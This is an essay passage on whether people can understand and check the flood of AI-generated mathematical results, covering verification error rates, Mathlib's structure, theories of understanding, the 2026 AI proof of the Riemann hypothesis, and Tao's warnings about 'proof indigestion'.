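The argument assumes that an expert who spends ten hours on a wrong result will notice that it is wrong. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems, gives a reason to doubt this. Mathematicians wrote the problems and others reviewed them. When Epoch AI, the research group that runs the collection, arranged second reviews of a random subsample, the reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The group corrected 135 and removed 12.

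The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the collection or the standard for an error may have changed between them. But if the whole difference came from reviewers missing mistakes, they caught only about one in eight. With checkers like that, 299 clean checks would support a limit of about 8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The formula does not account for missed errors, and a sample can look equally clean whether the results are correct or the checkers are careless. Checkers may also get worse over time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) argues that better automated checks can weaken the incentive to keep up human skill.

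The other large assumption is that experts can judge results one at a time and that people will use them one at a time, which they often won't. A long report, a large program or a chain of theorems may be useless if any part of it is wrong. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives the chance that a random check of such a whole misses every mistake. If the whole has n parts, of which f are wrong, and a checker looks at b of them, that chance is the number of ways to choose b parts from the n − f correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose b parts from all n.

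Bańka and Chudziak tried this on sets of claims from a fact-checking benchmark. Half the sets were entirely correct, the other half contained two false claims each, and a checker looked at five claims in every set. With 10 claims in a set, the sets with false claims passed 22 per cent of the time, and a set that passed had an 82 per cent chance of being entirely correct. With 80 claims, the sets with false claims passed 88 per cent of the time, and a pass raised the chance that a set was entirely correct only from 50 to 53 per cent. The results were almost bound to match the formula, because the claims were drawn at random and the benchmark's own answers served as the checker, but the experiment still illustrates the difficulty well. To be at least 80 per cent sure that a set that passed was entirely correct, a checker would have to look at 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80.

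The fixed sample did much better when the number of false claims grew in proportion to the size of the set. A set of 10 that passed then had an 82 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and a set of 80 had a 76 per cent chance. Sampling works poorly when a large set contains only a few errors. If only two of the 10 million results were wrong, experts would have to check nearly 8 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

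A low error rate is less reassuring when results build on one another. If a theorem relies on 100 earlier results, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is about 37 per cent.

Dependencies between results also make it harder to say what a check should cover. An expert with ten hours will usually trust the earlier results and check only whether the new one follows from them. Suppose that half of the year's results rely on a single false one. The sample will almost certainly miss the false result, and every result that relies on it may pass, because each does follow from what it cites. The experts could then report an error rate below 1 per cent when nearly half of the results were wrong. Tracing every result back to its foundations would avoid this, but it would take more than ten hours.

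In mathematics, Lean can do much of the tracing, because it also checks the earlier theorems that a proof uses, though people still have to judge any definitions those theorems share. Experimental findings have no equivalent of Lean. Heidari and Mohseni propose that anyone whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands should say so. With such a record, people who discovered a false result could at least look up what relied on it and decide what to withdraw.

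## Does a falling share mean that understanding has collapsed?

A falling understood share does not by itself mean that understanding has collapsed. Someone who reads fifty books a year reads a smaller share of the new ones when publishers bring out more, but doesn't become more ignorant. In the field with 100,000 expert hours, ten doublings of output cut the understood share about a thousandfold, but people still came to understand 485 results a year. Whether they missed much depends on what was in the other ten million results, which the share doesn't reflect because it counts every result equally.

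### What counts as one result

The share also depends on how people divide a subject into results. If a machine printed ten million sums of odd numbers as separate theorems, anyone who knew the dot picture would understand all of them at once.

Something similar happens in Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics written in Lean. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, mapped which of its 308,129 entries use which others. When a contributor proves a theorem about multiplication, a program can generate the matching theorem about addition. A textbook would say "similarly for addition", but the library gains a second theorem. The rest of the library rarely uses these copies. In one group of 129 theorems about addition, 119 had no uses. Across the whole library, no other entry uses 109,088 (44.8 per cent) of the 243,725 theorems. People could probably leave many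 of those unstudied without losing much, which is a reason to give results different weights.

### Weighting by importance

Suppose that the second most important result matters half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and the k-th 1/k as much. This pattern is called Zipf's law, after the linguist who noticed it in the frequencies of words. Suppose also that people understand the 5,000 most important of 10 million results, which would take the experts in the running example about ten years. By count, that is 0.05 per cent. By weight, it is

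(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/5,000) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000,000) = 9.09/16.70,

or about 54 per cent. The sum of the first n terms is close to ln(n) + 0.577, so it grows very slowly. If machines produced 10,000 times as many results, the bottom of the fraction would rise only to 25.91, and the top 5,000 would still carry 35 per cent of the weight.

But this depends heavily on how quickly importance falls with rank.

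| Weight of the k-th result | Covered by the top 5,000 of 10 million | Covered by the top 5,000 of 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√k | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1/k^0.86 | 28% | 7% |
| 1/k | 54% | 35% |
| 1/k^1.28 | 93% | 92% |

*Empirical analysis on a keyword-based semantic system* (2008) found an exponent of 0.86 for how often keywords appear in the journal *PNAS*, where 65 per cent of the keywords were used only once. The other exponent, 1.28, is a rough estimate from Li and colleagues' data on how often Mathlib's most-used entries are used, though a curve that eventually drops off faster fits those data better. With any exponent above 1, the weights add up to a finite total even if the list never ends. So in the last row, 5,000 results would cover about 92 per cent of the weight however many more the machines produced.

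Neither exponent measures the importance of results, and I know of no study that does.

### Finding the top 5,000

The table also assumes that people can pick out the important results before they understand them. Under Zipf's law, if the experts overlooked only the ten most important results, their coverage would drop from 54 to 37 per cent. If they could identify the top 100,000 but not rank them, and chose 5,000 of those at random, they would cover about 3.6 per cent on average.

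People can sometimes recognise that a result is important from its statement alone. Mathematicians cared about the four-color theorem for more than a century before anyone proved it. But a result that answers a question nobody had asked has no such history of interest, and the most useful part of a proof may be its method, which people discover only by studying the proof.

Usage data are of limited help because they accumulate only after others have built on a result, and Li and colleagues show that even then they can be misleading. The rule that everything equals itself is the second most used entry in Mathlib, with 69,580 uses, while the Chinese remainder theorem, a classic of number theory, isn't in the top 100. Two more sophisticated measures rank the foundations of category theory and the construction of the real numbers highly, and no entry is in the top ten on all three measures. Dirichlet's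 theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7, is a landmark of number theory, but no other file in the library builds on the file that proves it.

Contributors' own judgments don't predict use very well either. They can label a result a "theorem" or, if they consider it a stepping stone, a "lemma". On average, about 5.2 other entries use each theorem and 3.5 use each lemma, but the proportions with no uses are almost the same, at 37 per cent of theorems and 39 per cent of lemmas. Contributors may have meant something other than usefulness by the label, but then weighting results by use would not capture what they meant.

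The list of important results also changes. The 35 per cent figure is for the top 5,000 of 100 billion results, which may not be the same 5,000 that people already understand. If the new results are as important on average as the old ones, all 10 million old results carry only about 0.01 per cent of the weight. To stay at 35 per cent coverage, people would have to keep learning new results. They would have less to learn if the older results were mostly foundations that the newer ones rely on.

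### One theory, many results

Perhaps people should count the principles they understand rather than the results they understand. Kitcher (1989) argues in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* that science advances understanding by deriving many conclusions from the same few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus instructions for filling them in. A set of patterns unifies a subject better if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and sets stricter requirements for the arguments that fit them.

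One of his examples is solving equations. Schoolchildren learn a formula for quadratic equations. A change of variable turns a cubic into a sixth-degree equation that is quadratic in y³, so the same formula solves it. A similar trick works for equations of the fourth degree. Mathematicians knew all this by the end of the eighteenth century, but Joseph-Louis Lagrange thought the tricks did not explain why such formulas exist. Évariste Galois later found a single criterion, based on the symmetries of an equation's solutions, that explains the familiar cases and applies to equations of every degree. Someone who understands Galois's theory understands something about infinitely many equations, including ones that nobody has written down.

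Kitcher's demand for strictness rules out a pattern like "Start from the axioms and apply the rules of logic," which fits every theorem in Mathlib but explains none of them. If that pattern counted, anyone who had learned the axioms would understand all of mathematics.

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, gives a related account with more weight on what a person can do. He holds that you understand something better if you can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation in your head. He observes that students who have just crammed for a logic exam may recite more facts than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. He hasn't memorised the derivation, but he can rebuild it from a few rules and strategies. A fellow graduate student once memorised an entire proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial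 step.

Wilkenfeld's account also deals with a difficulty for Kitcher's. Logicians can build "and", "or" and "not" out of a single connective meaning "not both". The resulting system is more unified than the usual ones, but people find it much harder to work with. For Wilkenfeld, a compressed representation counts as understanding only if a human mind can unpack it. So if a machine found one theory that covered all 10 million results, but nobody could use it, the theory wouldn't add to anyone's understanding.

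If people can use it, though, the limit K/N is far less worrying. One theory might take 2,000 hours to learn, ten times as long as a typical result in the running example, and cover a million results. The understood share could then rise while output grew, but only if the new results had a common structure and somebody found it.

### Results with no short explanation

Some results may have no short explanation, because compression works only where there are regularities. A long string of alternating 0s and 1s can be described in a few words, but most strings have no such pattern. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ strings that are more than ten digits shorter. So in any code, fewer than one in a thousand n-digit strings can have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string itself.

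It is unclear how far this applies to science and mathematics. Theorems aren't random strings, and people tend to ask questions where they expect to find a pattern. Machines that worked through every question they could state might find many more results that are true for no reason a person could summarise.

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) similarly worries that AI systems might produce scientific theories that predict experiments very accurately but that no human can understand. He compares such theories to the moves of chess engines, which grandmasters trust because the engines win, even when the grandmasters can't explain the moves. Jeannot presents this as a risk and doesn't give an example of such a theory.

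The four-color theorem may have no short explanation, since fifty years of work have not removed the long list of cases from its proof. But this is very hard to show. The formulas for third- and fourth-degree equations looked like separate tricks until Galois found what they had in common. If many important results lack short explanations, people will have to learn them one at a time, and K/N will limit how many they can understand.

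### Who has to understand

So far, a result has counted as understood if at least one person understands it. To guard against retirements, a field might require three people to understand each result, each spending the full 200 hours. The 97,000 hours would then cover 161 results a year instead of 485.

Specialists can also divide the understanding of a result among themselves, as they did with the classification of finite simple groups. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a similar case in physics, a paper with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. Five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimenters could not have revised the theory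 if the results had required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding what they know, or the community knows things that none of its members knows. He is writing about knowledge, which is easier to get from other people than understanding is. But his example shows that the human baseline was never one person who understood everything, since by that standard understanding of particle physics had collapsed long before AI.

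Heidari and Mohseni cite a warning by the philosopher Kenneth Boyd that group understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. Wilkenfeld likewise says that knowing whom to ask is not understanding. Hardwig's physicists could eventually reach a colleague who knew how the team got a number, but people who rely on a machine may have no such colleague.

This is also part of Heidari and Mohseni's reply to the objection that science loses understanding all the time and survives, since few researchers can do by hand what their statistical software does. They answer that when people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding it required usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, but AI can take over a task without anyone keeping that understanding. Earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can do the whole job, including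 the criticism that would otherwise expose its mistakes.

I think this reply is right about work that people used to do themselves. It is weaker for results that people would never have found without AI, because a field can fail to understand millions of these results without losing any understanding it already had.

### Share and stock

To tell these apart, one has to look at the stock of understanding, meaning the total amount that living people understand. Suppose each understood result depends on one person, and a fortieth of those people retire each year without passing on what they know. If people come to understand K new results a year, the stock S changes to

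S × (1 − 1/40) + K.

The number of understood results settles at 40K, where gains equal losses. If K is 485, that number is 19,400, and it stays there even if output doubles every year and the understood share falls towards zero.

Suppose that K drops to 100, perhaps because fewer people bother to study the results or have the skill to. The stock starts to fall towards 4,000, and after thirty years it is down to about 11,200. In a year with 10 million results, the share of new results that people understand is 0.001 per cent instead of 0.005 per cent. Both figures are close to zero, although a field with the higher one maintains its understanding and a field with the lower one loses most of it. If results are equally important, a higher share can even accompany less learning. People who understand 100 of a field's 1,000 new results have a share of 10 per cent, but they learn less than people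 who understand 485 of 10 million.

"Collapse" should mean a large fall in the stock of understanding, weighted by importance, since forgetting Galois's theory would be worse than forgetting hundreds of isolated facts. Thurston describes such a collapse in the study of foliations, where the theorems stayed in the journals while fewer and fewer people understood them. A falling share is better described as growing dependence, at least where people use results they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni treat the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of how much a field depends on AI.

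Economists have used "collapse" in a similar way. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model an economy in which AI gives people good personalised advice. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts in response, the general knowledge those efforts would have produced eventually vanishes, even though the advice is still good. Beyond some point, more accurate advice can leave people worse off. The MIT Stone Center summarises the analysis as calling for a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild the stock of public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

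That is a drastic policy to base on a theoretical model, and the model doesn't show that such a collapse is under way. But the model does describe how the stock could fall regardless of how many results machines produce. The running example kept the experts' time for understanding fixed at 97,000 hours, whereas in the model people choose how much effort to make, and good answers from a machine give them a reason to make less.

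## What happened to AI proofs that were verified before anyone understood them?

The most famous of these proofs, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in the autumn of 2026. Mathematicians accepted it as correct within about a day, but two weeks later they could explain its outline and not its hardest step. Earlier that autumn, an AI had solved a prize problem about the flow of fluids, and several hundred other results on open problems had been released.

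### Certified in a day

Prime numbers become rarer along the number line at a predictable average rate. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets the tightest possible limit on how far their actual count strays from that prediction. Formally, it states that the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero only on the line of complex numbers with real part ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

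On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one came as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with no paper to explain them. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file had compiled without errors by the same evening. A checker called nanoda, written independently of Lean's own, had accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

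The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint certificate that the statement and the proof are correct. It follows four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Buzzard first discusses whether a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of it, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed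 to have checked all the important ones carefully.

Next, the code has to compile. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory and the company had to lend him a much larger one. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof. Two programs then confirmed that its theorem exactly matches the one in Mathlib, and several checkers accepted the proof. Lean's own checker had recently contained the kind of bug that can let a false proof through, so it helps that two of the other checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

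The verified proof settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true about as firmly as mathematicians can settle anything, and the answer was immediately useful. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". They could now drop that condition from all of them, although nobody could yet say why the hypothesis held.

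### Why there was no paper

Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting anything so unreadable would be inappropriate. Three days later he called the figure a joke. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he found the large number funny, had let the proof grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. The real length was about 60,000 pages, which would take a working year to read at two minutes a page.

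Length was only part of the problem. Alpöge also did not yet understand the proof well enough to write a good paper. He had guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). He admitted he had little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, the highly symmetric functions that much of the argument relies on. Claude's written version didn't fill the gap. For example, its first theorem opened with the obvious point that a number other than ½ must be either more or less than ½.

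Appel and Haken had at least designed their proof of the four-color theorem, whereas Alpöge had designed only part of his. He said he would do his best to understand the rest and then write it up properly.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

People began to shorten the proof almost immediately. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, give these sizes:

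| Date | Version | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Original | 17,507,967 |
| 25 November | Compact edition | about 76,000 |
| 25 November | Readable edition | about 300,000 (Rubinstein) or 477,927 (Dehaye) |
| 26 November | Original, after trimming by the Lean community | 13,737,791 |
| 27 November | Readable edition, after further changes | 480,238 |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced the compact and readable editions with Claude. Both size figures for the readable edition refer to the same release. Dehaye's higher figure is the edition's size when the Lean community imported it into its own collection, and may include comments, blank lines or supporting files that the lower figure leaves out. The compact edition proves the same theorems as the original, stated in identical words, and passed all of Rubinstein's checks on 26 November.

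An AI system can shorten a proof without anyone understanding it, because Lean rejects any change that breaks the proof. The system can delete or merge steps, run the checker, and keep whatever still works. Dehaye reports that contributors merged more than 6,000 changes in a week, at a peak rate of 460 an hour, which is far too fast for anyone to learn much from them. By 27 November, progress had nearly stopped. After 2,000 further changes, the readable edition was no shorter, and the number of definitions and theorems that the final result depends on had fallen by only 1.5 per cent.

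The readable edition is also four to six times as long as the compact one, so the people who made it evidently did not think fewer lines meant easier reading. A short program can be harder to follow than a long one if its author has removed the intermediate steps and explanations.

Shortening the proof still helps. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need nearly ninety working years to read the original and less than five months to read the compact edition. Cutting unnecessary steps also leaves less to search through for the essential ideas. But someone who had read all 76,000 lines of the compact edition might still not understand why the theorem is true, like someone who has only checked the induction for the odd numbers.

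### What people could explain by early December

People could explain the plan of the proof. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two familiar steps.

The estimate concerns sums over the primes up to x, with the expected value subtracted. The proof shows that a certain combination of these sums is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small, so the primes exceed their expected value by hardly more than the square root of x. This bound holds for every x in a window from some number Y to Y^(3/2). For example, a window that starts at 10,000 would end at a million. There are such windows arbitrarily far along the number line.

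The next step uses the link between the primes and the zeta function. Roughly, each zero of the function adds a wave to the primes' deviation from their average, and zeros further to the right add waves that grow faster. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push the sum above the limit in one of these windows, so no such zero exists. The zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line, so there are none on the left either, and they must all lie on it.

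The estimate is the difficult part. To prove it, Claude chained about √x theta lifts, which are operations that carry automorphic forms from one setting to another. When x is a trillion, that is about a million lifts. The proof also uses several other advanced theories.

The first written accounts relied on unproved steps at this point. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the original proof with three AI systems. It works through the simplest case in full, but in general it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett lists a 73-page account, drafted by Claude under Jimmie Adriazola's direction, that specifies exactly which steps it takes on trust. McBurnett also lists a later 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein. These accounts are valuable aids, but AI systems did much of the writing, so they are weak evidence of how well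 the people directing those systems understand the proof. Around 24 November, Buzzard was still saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

The Riemann proof draws on so many fields of mathematics that it is hard for any one person to master. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined two different fields. These numbers are rough, because Zador isn't a mathematician and had software assign the fields. But in Torres's digest of early reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio also describes the argument as broad, drawing on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The computer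 scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. A group of specialists may well understand the proof between them before any one person does.

According to McBurnett, within ten days of the release Axiom had extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although the result still depends on three published theorems. This extension mainly shows that the method is reusable, because AI systems can now adapt proofs too. It would be good evidence of understanding if people had done it unaided.

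On the same day as Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements false as printed and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo presumably understood his argument far better than anyone yet understands Claude's, but that did not make it correct, and the same was true of Kempe and his proof of the four-color theorem.

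### What the Clay Institute is waiting for

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but does not award the prize. The institute expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It acknowledges that it wrote its rules when computers were much less capable of verifying proofs, but maintains that the principles behind them remain valid and concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

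Under rules revised in 2018, the institute considers a solution only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The Riemann proof had no proper paper by early December, so the two-year wait had presumably not begun.

The proof has already gained some acceptance without being understood. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it within a day. Torres records that on the day of the release, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes predicted that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. This has a partial precedent, since most mathematicians in Mejia-Ramos and Weber's survey already believed some proofs because a journal had published them, though they could assume that the author, at least, understood the argument.

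The institute is right to treat checking a proof and understanding it separately. It set up the prizes partly to deepen human understanding, and paying a million dollars for a certificate would do little for that. But if a prize depends on understanding, the institute needs a way to tell when people understand a proof, and the December statement does not include one.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

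The Clay Mathematics Institute had faced a similar case in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a proof by one of its models that the solutions do not always stay smooth. In Zador's summary, the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes it. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute described the problem as "apparently" settled, hoped for waves of new human understanding, and promised a deliberately unhurried evaluation.

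In this case, at least one route to the answer began with an approach that people had invented and could explain. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, in a private collaboration that made heavy use of AI models, obtained related results by extending the work of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had already shown that fluids can blow up in this way under rough forces. Buckmaster credits them with the ideas that made this approach to the problem possible. The Riemann proof also built on known mathematics, but no such group of experts was ready to explain its central estimate.

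The episode also changed the order in which mathematicians announce and explain their work. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed on 9 September that mathematicians who wrote the Navier–Stokes papers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it. If Lean verification is enough to win priority, an author who stops to explain a proof risks someone else claiming the theorem first, and has less to gain from explaining it afterwards.

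### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an internal model. Its size depends on what one counts: 722 papers (Buzzard), 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026) or 377 results (Kakaes).

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed at least some success on about 9 per cent of them. Critics had complained that OpenAI didn't give the number of problems attempted for its ten August proofs.

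Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the problems, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, on Xena, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with some Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. For many papers, nobody had yet run all the tests, though Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining ones would fail.

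OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The three withdrawn papers are 0.4 per cent of the 722. This figure is only a minimum for the error rate, because people came across these mistakes rather than checking a random sample.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the results come with an explanation by a person who understands them, but there is reason to think the number was small at first. According to Kakaes, most of the results came from a single prompt, so usually nobody had worked through the argument alongside the model. A writer quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon thought that most of the papers, and perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs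 in the release and checked that they were internally consistent, but says he did not understand any of them.

Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If an expert needs 200 hours to understand a result, as in the running example, the 372 problems would take 74,400 hours, or about 37 working years. Clearer papers would reduce that time. The writer on Mathstodon mentions a colleague who asked Claude for a clearer version of one paper and got it. OpenAI has promised to improve the exposition in future releases.

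### Tao's pipeline

In August, before any of these announcements, Tao warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He had already seen dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, on a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to.

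Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds the steps it leaves out. Pursued alone, that goal produces many wrong solutions, so someone must verify them. A verified proof may still be impossible to follow, so someone must also write a clear exposition. Other mathematicians must then digest the result, coming to accept and value it and using it in their own work. The last stage is canonicalization, in which the result enters textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable.

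Before AI, mathematicians could rely on counting solved problems because the other stages tended to follow. Work on a hard problem usually produced new techniques, trained students and eventually led to textbooks. Tao expects this link to weaken when companies optimise for solved problems alone. His point broadens the idea that understanding was a by-product of checking.

Tao also doubts that polished writing is enough to help people digest a proof. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI system can remove these traces and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao still has a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand Bourgain's way of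 thinking by struggling through such papers.

Tao predicts that if AI systems produce an abundance of proofs, they will cause what he calls "proof indigestion" at every stage from verification to textbooks. Proofs will pile up faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs will pile up faster than people can get readable accounts of them. Correct, readable proofs will overwhelm volunteer referees, and too many will be published to work into textbooks.

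The Riemann proof avoided the first of these pile-ups, because computers verified it in a day, but got caught in the second. The October release got caught in both. About 55 per cent of its papers came without Lean code, so someone still has to read or formalise them to verify them, and they are hard to read. AI may clear the second pile-up sooner than the earliest accounts suggest, since Rubinstein had a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof the day after its release, though people would still have to find time to study such guides.

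It is too early to judge the prediction about referees. OpenAI put its papers in a public online repository instead of sending them to journals first, and there was no Riemann paper to referee. The work on Masullo's draft suggests that AI agents could reduce referees' work by taking over much of the search for errors. But Tao believes journals still need human referees, because no automatic filter can make a community accept and value a result.

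Signs of trouble have already appeared at the last stage. Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, objects that the shortened Riemann proof uses a certain positive number without calculating it. He thinks the Lean community is about to settle a related question of definition by precedent, in a way other mathematicians might reject. Contributors could merge thousands of changes in the week after the release, but Dehaye could find no good place to argue about this question. He blames the norms of the places where mathematicians collaborate, which they developed when proofs were scarce.

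## Can people check a result they do not understand?

People can confirm that a result is correct without understanding why it holds, as they did when computers checked every step of the Riemann proof. Cryptographers had shown long before that a person can become convinced that a claim is true without learning anything else. But someone still has to understand the claim and judge whether the test fits it.

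### Two balls and a color-blind friend

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure in which one person convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Anna wants to convince her color-blind friend Ben that they are different colors. Ben holds up one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he brings them out and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If she couldn't tell the balls apart, she would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

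After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that Anna sees a difference, but he still can't see it himself and doesn't know which ball is red. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined precisely what it means for him to learn nothing else. Ben knows each time whether he swapped the balls, so he could write out a record of 20 rounds with correct answers without Anna. He can't learn anything from the record that he couldn't have worked out alone, and it wouldn't convince a third person. Ben is convinced only because he watched Anna answer when she didn't know how the coin had landed.

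The idea works for much more than colored balls. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, anyone with a proof that a computer can check quickly can convince others that the proof exists without showing them any of it. So a company with a Lean proof of a famous conjecture could, in principle, convince every mathematician that it has one while keeping the proof's ideas secret.

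In January 2020, a team of computer scientists proved that someone with an ordinary computer can become convinced that a program will eventually stop, however long it runs, by questioning two provers that have unlimited computing power and share entangled quantum particles. The same proof settled the Connes embedding conjecture, a problem in a distant field whose specialists could not yet follow the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Graced With Knowledge, Mathematicians Seek to Understand* (2020) compares these specialists to people who get certified answers from aliens with no explanation.

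However, Anna would pass Ben's test just as easily if both balls were red and one had a scratch he hadn't noticed. To conclude that the balls are different colors, Ben has to know that they are otherwise identical, and he can't learn that from extra rounds.

### Checking without the idea

Lean also checks arguments without understanding them, because it only compares each step with a list of rules. People can check a result in the same way if the calculation is short. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a single social media post. The conjecture said that a polynomial map must be reversible if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. A reader can calculate that the determinant is always −2, and then confirm that the map sends several points to the same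 place, so it can't be reversible. The reader needs some algebra and a little calculus, but doesn't need to know where the map came from.

Confirming that a result is wrong can be easier still. Someone who can't follow a 50-page proof may be able to tell whether one disputed step follows from the step before it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of narrow check to compare AI models on questions that people may be unable to answer. One model writes a question, another answers it, and the first looks for a specific error in the answer, for example by finding a counterexample to one of its claims. A panel of other models judges the objection, and if they disagree, people decide.

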